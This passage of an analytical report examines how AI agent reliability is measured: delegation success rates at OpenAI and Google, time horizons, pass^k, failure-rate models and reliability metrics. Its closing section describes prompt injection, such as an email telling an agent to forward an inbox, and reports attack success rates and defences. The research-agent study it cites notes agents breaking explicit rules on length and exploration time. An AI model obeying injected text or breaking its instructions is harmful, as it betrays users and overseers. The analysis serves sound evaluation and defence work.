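With differences this large, the overall rate depends on what researchers delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise. In an extreme case, if researchers had delegated only the last kind of task in March, and 39% of what they delegated in October was monitoring, the overall rate would have risen from 25% to 46% even if no agent had improved.

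The real shift was surely smaller, but some of it went in that direction. In the September post, monitoring and technical help stand out among the kinds of agent use that grew between January and August, and agents do best at these tasks. Researchers also gave agents more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the rate. Comparing March with October within each kind of task would separate the two effects. Monitoring also raises doubt about the time estimates, because watching a training run for three hours may be no harder than watching it for ten minutes.

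An agent that succeeds 35% of the time can still be well worth using. If a researcher spends 15 minutes describing a six-hour task and checking the result, the agent saves 2.1 hours of work on average in return, provided the failures are easy to spot. In an internal OpenAI poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, though they were rating their own company's product. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

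### Google's figures for Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI research and development has not significantly accelerated end to end, though agents are automating some components while people remain involved. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that staff delegate entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The article also reports that about 88% of changes still need a person to edit them, that a person checks every change before release, and that Argon solves about half the tasks in an internal test.

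Google's 11.9% and OpenAI's 46% have different denominators, so the gap doesn't show that Google's agents are four times worse. OpenAI's figure is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, while Google's is a share of all pull requests, including those that nobody considered handing over completely. If engineers delegated 15% of their changes outright and the agent completed four in five of them, the share would be 12%. The 75% figure counts lines of code, so it can understate the engineer's contribution. An engineer who rewrites the difficult tenth of a program may have done most of the thinking.

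### Naam's argument

Google also published success rates by task length, for a single period. Naam uses these and OpenAI's rates to work out 80% time horizons for real work of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He then estimates current models' time horizons on METR's suite, using the rule of thumb that links time horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmark estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-work figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do at work, and that the gap is widening.

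Part of the 33-fold gap comes from extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using that measured value, the gaps would be 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google, but the comparison would then be with an older model from another company.

His choice of an 80% success rate also has a large effect, as OpenAI's published rates show. If each band behaves like a single task at its logarithmic midpoint (2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer), those two points determine a curve of the kind METR fits for its time horizons.

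| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace in METR's chart, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% values are much less certain because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Naam adjusted OpenAI's fuller results, so the match with his 16-minute figure is partly luck. But the table suggests that the slow growth he claims for the 80% horizon from June to October may not hold at 50%.

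The flatter slope also affects what "16 minutes" means. If success depends mainly on the kind of task, length predicts little, so the curve is nearly flat and reaches 80% only at very short lengths. An agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks is more reliable at some kinds of task than others, and the 16 minutes doesn't mark a length beyond which it becomes untrustworthy.

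Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. That seems fair, since a person would have failed at many of those requests too. But the result depends heavily on the size of the allowance. In the rough calculation above, the October 80% horizon rises from 16 minutes to 26 if 10% of the tasks were impossible, and to 44 if 20% were. Even 44 minutes is only about a twelfth of nine hours, so this adjustment alone does not close the gap with the benchmark estimate.

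The difference between an expert's time and an outsider's could account for more. METR's baseliners are skilled but new to the code, whereas OpenAI's estimates may describe somebody who knows the company's systems. If so, a task that OpenAI puts at 16 minutes might take one of METR's baseliners up to 160. Naam accepts that this could create a gap of up to tenfold, but replies that the factors of 33 and 41 are larger. Dividing them by ten leaves only 3.3 and 4.1, and the other uncertainties are easily that big. The full factor of ten may not apply, though, because the September post refers only to the time "a human" would take.

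Errors in the time estimates directly affect the measured horizon. If every estimate is half what it should be, the true horizon is twice as long as the measured one. Estimates that leave out the hours a person would have spent on failed ideas make OpenAI's tasks look shorter than they are and its agents look weaker. Estimates that are too high for simple chores would make the tasks look longer and the agents stronger.

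The choice of tasks is the hardest thing to correct for, because it can bias the results in either direction. Researchers who delegate only what they expect an agent to complete raise its measured success rate. As agents improve, the same researchers may delegate harder work, so the success rate may stay flat. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to iXBT, and someone running four agents can risk giving one of them a task it is unlikely to complete.

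METR had a related problem in measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to do it without AI. The measured speed-up was therefore probably too small. OpenAI's data come from ordinary use, so nobody had to work without AI, but the data leave out work that researchers never tried to delegate.

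Naam is probably right that agents do much worse at these companies' work than benchmark horizons imply. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, though Newsroom America adds that people disagree about why. The factor of 33 is much less well supported, because it divides one estimate by another and the two measure time differently. It isn't a sound way to convert a benchmark horizon into a workplace one.

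### Work that calls for judgement

Another approach keeps the controlled conditions of a test but uses tasks without a checkable answer. METR did this in its November 2026 update, which MIT Technology Review covered and Newsroom America summarised. METR asked models to design evaluations, none of which its researchers considered useful. It also had the models score philosophical arguments, and they fell short of human performance.

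Both tasks test a kind of judgement that a two-hour programming problem may not require. Someone designing an evaluation has to foresee how it could mislead, and someone scoring an argument has to tell a sound objection from a fluent one. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably, a design can clear that bar and still not be worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. When only experts can score the work, each data point takes a good deal of their time, and their standards may drift.

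In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents whole research projects, in a study described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They chose two unpublished AI papers, so that no model could have seen the results in training or looked them up, and asked the papers' authors to write out their main research questions. Agents then had six days, thousands of dollars of credit for calling AI models, and computing power to answer the questions and write their own papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and unambiguously rejected both.

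The agents could do the engineering but struggled to decide what was worth doing. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. An AI reviewing tool flagged many of the faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They also broke explicit rules about paper length and exploration time. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their credit unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. A test that assigned no value to resources would not have revealed this.

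Two rejections prove little on their own. Leading conferences reject most submissions, and the authors had spent months on questions that the agents worked on for six days. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach, as the researchers acknowledge. A stronger comparison would give a few capable people the same questions and the same six days, and have reviewers judge all the papers blind. The agents' logs, which the team spent over a hundred hours analysing, are more persuasive evidence than the verdicts, because abandoning a good idea over bad data is a mistake regardless of who reviews the paper.

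### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index take their tasks from paid work outside AI companies. For GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a financial spreadsheet. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of these comparisons. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0%.

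The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Its 240 projects come from freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects include video animation, architectural drawings, product design and small computer games, and took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch met this standard on 2.5% of projects. That figure is a year old and is a poor guide to current agents, but it dates from about the same time as the GDPval result of nearly half.

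The two scores were so far apart partly because the tasks are different. GDPval's products are mostly documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models handle well, whereas many of the freelance projects require an agent to produce and inspect video, audio or 3D shapes. Larger projects also have more parts that can fail. If a client needs all 20 parts of a project to be good enough, and each independently has an 83% chance of that, the project succeeds only 2.4% of the time.

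Benchmark scoring also differs from how clients judge work. GDPval counts ties in the AI's favour, so an AI that matched professionals in quality and tied with them in a fifth of comparisons would score 60%, not 50%. A win shows only which document a professional preferred, and both could be unusable or both excellent. The Remote Labor Index measures whether the work is good enough to hand over, which is closer to what a client pays for. It may underrate an agent whose animation needs ten minutes of repair, since a freelancer would normally get comments from the client and send a second version.

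GDPval is more informative for an employer who wants first drafts of reports, and the Remote Labor Index is more informative for one who hopes to stop hiring freelance animators. In both benchmarks, someone has already turned the client's wishes into a written brief and collected the files. The agent gets one attempt and cannot ask the client questions. Working out that brief may be a large part of a consultant's or designer's job.

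## Whether success repeats and survives ordinary changes

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score one attempt at each job, but a lot of work recurs. A company runs its payroll every month, and an agent that got it right in March may get it wrong in April. By then somebody may also have reworded the instructions or updated the payroll software.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

The property-tax example used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its stricter counterpart, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for a single task

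pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Evaluators calculate these for each task and then average over the suite. The order matters, as two invented agents with the same average success rate show:

| | Agent A: always solves the same 80% of tasks | Agent B: solves every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.999% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |

Agent B's pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Raising the average success rate to the eighth power would also give 17% for Agent A, which is wrong because A never fails a task that it can do.

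Agent A suits a manager who can find out which tasks it solves and give it only those. With an easy way to catch failures, Agent B can retry until it succeeds, so it can eventually do every task, taking 1.25 attempts on average. Without one, B has only about a one-in-six chance of getting a monthly payroll right eight months in a row.

Real agents fall in between. GPT-5, for example, always solved a third of METR's two-hour tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its average would be 50%, its pass^8 33% and its pass@8 67%.

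Evaluators have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* gives the usual method, which is to calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the pass^4 estimate is 21%. Simply raising the 75% success rate to the fourth power gives 32%, and this approach overestimates pass^4 on average. The usual method cannot estimate pass^8 from only five attempts per task.

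### The constant-failure-rate model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. A task consists of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and a longer task has more of them. If every minute of human work brings the same small chance of a fatal mistake, success decays exponentially:

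P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. Its chance of making a fatal mistake is about 0.07% for each minute the task would take a person.

The model has only one number to estimate, and Ord found that it fitted METR's early data reasonably well. It predicts that an agent will have success rate p on tasks of length t = h × log₂(1/p), so the 80% horizon should be 0.32h, or about a third of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was nearly 11. Agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than the model predicts.

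In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how the risk of failure changes with time:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

When κ = 1, this is Ord's original model. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for METR's human baseliners. Ord took this to mean that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later hour.

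The same curve can appear even if no task has a falling failure rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate falls from 100% on the very shortest tasks to 75% on one-hour tasks, but only from 47% to 44% between ten-hour and twenty-hour tasks. The decline slows because the agent fails nearly all the longer tasks of the first kind, so its remaining successes come from the second kind. The failure rate within each task is constant throughout. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a Weibull curve with κ below 1, however precisely measured, is compatible with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task.

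Repeated runs help distinguish these possibilities. If the failure rate is constant, two successes in a row on a task of length t are as likely as one success on a task of length 2t, because (2^(−t/h))² = 2^(−2t/h). This still holds if tasks have different half-lives, provided the mix of half-lives is the same at every task length. If the failure rate falls during a task, two successes at length t should be as likely as one success at some length greater than 2t. If it rises, the equivalent length should be less than 2t.

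In METR's data for the stronger models, the median model was as likely to succeed twice on a task of length t as to succeed once on a task of about 1.4t in the current suite, or 1.3t in the original one. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which the same preprint cites, found a similar pattern. The task length at which agents have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

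So the runs lean towards a rising failure rate, the opposite of Ord's revised view, but the evidence is weak. When the analysis used only tasks with measured human times, it did not rule out a constant rate for any of the ten strongest models on the current suite. The author did much of the mathematics and coding with AI assistants and then checked it. The author also warns that a rising rate could mean either that mistakes accumulate during a task or that long tasks are harder for agents than their length implies. Giving agents the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same task would help to distinguish these explanations, but METR's data contain no such experiment.

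If the risk of failure is mostly at the start, a supervisor gains more from one early check than from several later ones. If mistakes accumulate, it is better to divide the work into short pieces and check each. If some tasks are beyond the agent, choosing tasks well helps more than either kind of checking.

### How long is a 99% horizon?

Someone might want an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 on work that nobody will check. METR publishes no time horizon at that success rate, so any figure for it has to be extrapolated from a curve. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

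Under Ord's original model, the 99% horizon is

960 × log₂(1/0.99) = 960 × 0.0145 = 14 minutes.

METR's logistic curve uses odds, which are 1 at a 50% success rate, 4 at 80% and 99 at 99%. The two known horizons fix its slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(960/186) = 1.386 / 1.641 = 0.845.

The 99% horizon is then 960 / 99^(1/0.845) = 960 / 230, or about 4 minutes. A Weibull curve through the same two points has κ = 0.69 and gives about 2 minutes.

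| Curve | Points used | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 50% only | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Constant rate | 80% only | 3.1 hours | 8 minutes |
| Logistic | 50% and 80% | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes |
| Weibull | 50% and 80% | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes |

The first row misses the 80% horizon, which counts against it, but its 14 minutes could still be closest to the truth, because a curve can fit at 50% and 80% and be badly wrong at 99%. The gap between the last two figures can also be much larger than it is here. Comparing curves fitted to METR's data, Ord reports a 99% horizon 20 times shorter with the Weibull than with the logistic. The logistic fits a little better, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

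These curves are hard to tell apart because their predictions barely differ on short tasks. On four-minute tasks, the constant-rate curve predicts that Claude Mythos Preview fails 0.3% of the time, the logistic 1.0% and the Weibull 1.6%. Distinguishing these rates takes many hundreds of attempts and accurate scoring, since wrongly rejecting one correct answer in a hundred would raise an observed failure rate of 0.3% to 1.3%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* states that METR had too little data to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

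The inputs are uncertain too. Naam gives the 80% horizon as four hours, which would raise the logistic estimate from 4 minutes to 10. The 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound. If it were really 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the estimate from Ord's original model would double to 28 minutes. The logistic estimate would fall by four fifths, to 50 seconds, because a longer 50% horizon makes the logistic curve flatter. It would be odd for improvement on long tasks to imply that the agent had become worse at short ones.

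An agent may not have a 99% horizon. These curves all approach 100% success as tasks get shorter, but if an agent misreads its instructions or loses its connection in 2% of attempts, whatever the task, it can't reach a 99% success rate even on very short tasks.

Forecasters sometimes assume that the 99% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon after a delay. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of 6.1 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the delay is about two years. With the logistic factor of 230, it is about two years and seven months. Both estimates assume that horizons at high success rates grow as fast as those at 50%. In 2025, METR found nearly equal doubling times for its 50% and 80% horizons (207 and 204 days), but the later results for Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit that pattern.

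### Twelve measures of reliability

The time horizon measures success under one set of conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, that cover a broader set of questions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are.

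| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
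| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Wording | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure |
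| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity, among tasks in which it broke a rule |

The robustness ratios cannot exceed 1. An agent's confidence can be calibrated without discriminating between successes and failures, and vice versa. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a manager decide which results to check.

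Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require an assistant to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. The other was the airline part of τ-bench. They kept 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Every agent attempted each task five times. Where the software allowed it, Rabanser and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in its output, to zero.

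In the fault test, software intercepted the agent's tool calls and gave each a 20% chance of a simulated problem, usually a timeout, server error, rate limit or lost connection, and occasionally an incomplete, garbled or empty reply. The environment test on τ-bench renamed fields, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber", rewrote times such as 14:00 as 2:00 PM, and wrapped replies in an extra layer of structure. On GAIA, it also changed the format of questions and search results.

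For the wording test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, using abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments to imitate how people type. To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the run records and judged whether the agent had broken rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account, and how serious each breach was.

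Accuracy rose much faster across those two years of releases than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed to repeat a success. They tended to use the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but their handling of paraphrases varied widely. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. They were generally better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

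### How much depends on the metrics and weights

The good results on the fault test may partly reflect how mild the test was. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before returning an error to the agent. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so only about 2.1% of calls return a fault to the agent. In a task with ten tool calls, the agent would encounter no faults in roughly four attempts out of five.

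The wording test has a different weakness, because a paraphrase can change the task. In one GAIA-style example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of the published rewordings names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. If a paraphrase left out a detail, the task would become harder, and the agent would seem sensitive to wording when it had been given worse instructions.

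A robustness ratio can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. If an agent normally solves tasks 1 to 50 out of 100, and solves tasks 26 to 75 after a change of format, its ratio is a perfect 1 even though it now fails half the tasks that somebody relied on it to do.

Some of the metrics that Rabanser and colleagues designed to be independent of accuracy still depend on it. An agent that fails every attempt has an outcome consistency of 1. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task has a consistency of 0.64. If its chance rises to 50%, its consistency falls to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the chance reaches 90%. The researchers found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Small models may also be consistent partly because they fail the same hard tasks every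 time.

Measuring with only five runs per task can make an agent look more consistent than it is. Agent B from the earlier example has a true outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, but its measured score over five runs would average 0.49. Agent A would correctly score 1. Five runs are enough to tell the two agents apart, but not to measure B's consistency accurately.

The Brier score tends to rise with accuracy. If an agent always states its true average success rate, it has no idea which attempts failed, yet its score is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%. This matters because of how Rabanser and colleagues combine the metrics:

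overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

They use the Brier score alone for predictability, so it makes up a third of the total. Outcome consistency and the results for faults and wording make up a ninth each. They do not count calibration and discrimination separately. They leave safety out of the total and report it on its own, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

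Other weights can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, the two agents have equal robustness:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Consistency of actions | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Consistency of resources | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Robustness (all three metrics) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Brier score | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Overall, with the published weights | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Average of outcome consistency and wording only | 0.93 | 0.73 |

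Agent D scores higher than Agent C under the published weights, even though it repeats its results far less reliably. An auditor who has to follow every step might still prefer D. An employer who wants correct payroll would choose C and probably wouldn't care what order it opened the files in. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and advise people to look at the metrics that matter for their own use.

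The finding that reliability has risen less than accuracy therefore needs some care, because a ten-point rise in one is not equivalent to a ten-point rise in the other. The fault and environment metrics, which make up two ninths of the total, were also already near their maximum for most models. The separate finding that agents often fail to repeat their successes does not depend on any weighting and is more useful to an employer. However, it comes from two suites with one harness each, and the τ-bench sample is so small that a single task changes the score by almost four percentage points.

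Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that. At the same accuracy, an agent that fails on a known set of tasks is much easier to deploy than one that fails unpredictably.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add two dimensions to the four. Recoverability is how quickly people can detect, stop and undo a failure, and governability is how well they can audit and constrain the system over time. They also recommend a stricter version of pass^k that counts an attempt only if it leaves the system in the correct state with no side effects. If an agent completes a task 95% of the time but causes side effects in 3% of those successes, its ordinary pass^8 is 66% and its strict pass^8 is 52%.

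Any change to a system's model, instructions or tools would require retesting the affected parts, since evidence about the old configuration may no longer apply. For example, a pass^8 score measured in March would be weak evidence about an agent whose developer replaced the model in April. None of this testing covers deliberate attempts to make an agent fail.

### Whether people would meet the same standard

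When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart used a success threshold of only 50% and so did not address reliable performance "at all". Commentators had worried that the model had outgrown METR's tasks, but he replied that there was plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at 80% success and more at 95%. He added that nobody had data at 95% or 99%, so nobody could know whether the curves at those thresholds would keep rising.

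Marcus is right that a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate doesn't justify leaving an agent alone with 16 hours of work. But "at all" is an overstatement, because METR's 80% horizons have also risen a great deal since 2023, though they are much shorter. He also doesn't address how often people succeed at the same tasks. If people fail half of them too, an agent with a 50% success rate may be as dependable as a person.

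*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits the kind of curve METR uses to the human baseliners' successes and failures. Their 50% horizon is 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137. But the human curve is flatter, and the two cross at about 4.5 hours, where both people and GPT-5 succeed a little over a third of the time. People do better than GPT-5 on longer tasks, and the curve puts their success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%.

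By the same curve, the baseliners' 80% horizon is about eight minutes and their 99% horizon is about one second. A fixed 80% or 99% standard may therefore be stricter than the level METR's own baseliners achieved. The one-second figure is implausible for skilled programmers, which shows that a curve fitted mainly to longer tasks reveals little about very high success rates. The estimate of four minutes for Claude Mythos Preview comes from the same kind of extrapolation.

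The post proposes a human-relative horizon, the task length up to which an agent succeeds more often than people do. The horizon was 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. It was 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, because that model's curve is almost parallel to the human one and the two cross only at an extremely long task length. The author warns against taking that number seriously.

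The larger problem is that METR considers its baseliners poorly motivated to finish long tasks. To see how much this could matter, the author assumed that well-motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The human-relative horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 then dropped from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. The claim that the model had overtaken people at practically every task length depends on an assumption about motivation that cannot be tested with METR's data.

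The rates are also hard to compare because each human attempt at a task comes from a different baseliner. A 50% rate could mean that half of the baseliners would succeed every time and the other half never would. An employer can hire from the first half, promote people who do well and stop giving a job to someone who keeps getting it wrong. Nobody has measured pass^8 for a person on these tasks, and it could be far higher than the group's average suggests.

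The fair standard for a claim that an agent performs at human level is the success rate of suitable, properly motivated people under the same conditions, even if that rate is well below 99%. When an employer is deciding whether to hand payroll over to an agent, the relevant figure is the error rate of the whole payroll office, including whoever checks the totals before the money goes out.

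## Hostile input, unauthorised actions and severe harm

Renamed data fields, server errors and clumsy paraphrases happen by accident. An attacker who wants a payroll agent to pay money into the wrong account will search for a message that the agent mishandles, and the agent's average success rate is a poor guide to whether such a message exists.

Let s(x) be an agent's chance of handling input x correctly. Its average performance is the mean of s(x) over the inputs it normally receives, and its worst-case performance is the lowest s(x) over all inputs an attacker could send. If a payroll agent handles 9,999 out of 10,000 equally common emails correctly, its average is 99.99%. An attacker who has found the remaining email will send only that one, and the agent will fail every time.

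### Superhuman Go programs that lose

KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. These opponents did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

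KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of an attack until it resists them. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games that KataGo played against itself in training began from handwritten positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found new variants online.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence by training new opponents against the improved versions. One won 91% of its games against the strongest KataGo from the end of 2023, which was searching 512 "visits" (roughly, positions examined) per move. The opponent exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones. The new attack held up less well than the old one when KataGo examined more positions, but a human expert could reproduce it too.

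KataGo was superhuman on average, and its results against ordinary opponents did not reveal the problem because those opponents had no reason to play so strangely. The 2024 result also shows why testing a repaired system only on old attacks is too easy. A new attacker is a better test, but it can only put an upper limit on worst-case performance, since somebody may later train a stronger one. Ruling that out would take a mathematical certificate. Commercial agents may be harder to attack than KataGo was, because attackers cannot always practise freely on them.

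### Text that an agent takes as an instruction

An agent that sorts emails may read one containing a request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In a prompt injection, the agent treats such text as an instruction. The injection is indirect if the text arrives in material that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a document or a code repository, and direct if the user types the text to override the developer's rules. A language model receives the rules, the user's request and the email as one long text, and it has to learn which parts to obey.

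Indirect attacks seem harder to resist. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety test report released with the model in September 2026, gives a success rate of 99.99% against OpenAI's direct test attacks and 99.79% against its indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for the previous generation.

Independent evidence comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models without the user noticing. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Some succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

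These rates are for a single attempt. An attacker who can try again is more likely to succeed at least once, just as an agent's pass@k score rises with the number of attempts. The table uses the pass@k formula for independent attempts to make these rates comparable with those from a later Gray Swan test for OpenAI, which allowed 15 attempts at each scenario.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
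|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 7% (calculated) |
| Gray Swan's public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 74% (calculated) |
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 3% (calculated) |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 selected attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 selected attacks | GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

An attacker has an 8.5% chance of success against Gemini 2.5 Pro in one attempt, and the same chance against GPT-6 Astra over 15 attempts. Quoting both figures without the number of attempts would wrongly make the two models look equally vulnerable.

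The calculated figures are rough. Repeated attempts add less than the formula predicts if some scenarios are nearly immune and others weak, but an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than it predicts. GPT-6 Astra's 3% and 8.5% also come from different attacks. Variation between scenarios cannot explain the gap because it would push the 3% down, so Gray Swan's attacks or scenarios were probably harder than OpenAI's.

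OpenAI's defence resembles KataGo's. It trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and the share of indirect attacks they resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That cuts failures by a factor of 18, a large improvement for someone whose agent occasionally meets a hostile web page. Yet at a failure rate of 0.21%, a persistent attacker would still have an even chance of success after about 330 independent attempts. An attacker can also target many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read the same hostile page and the rate held, about 21 of them would follow its instructions.

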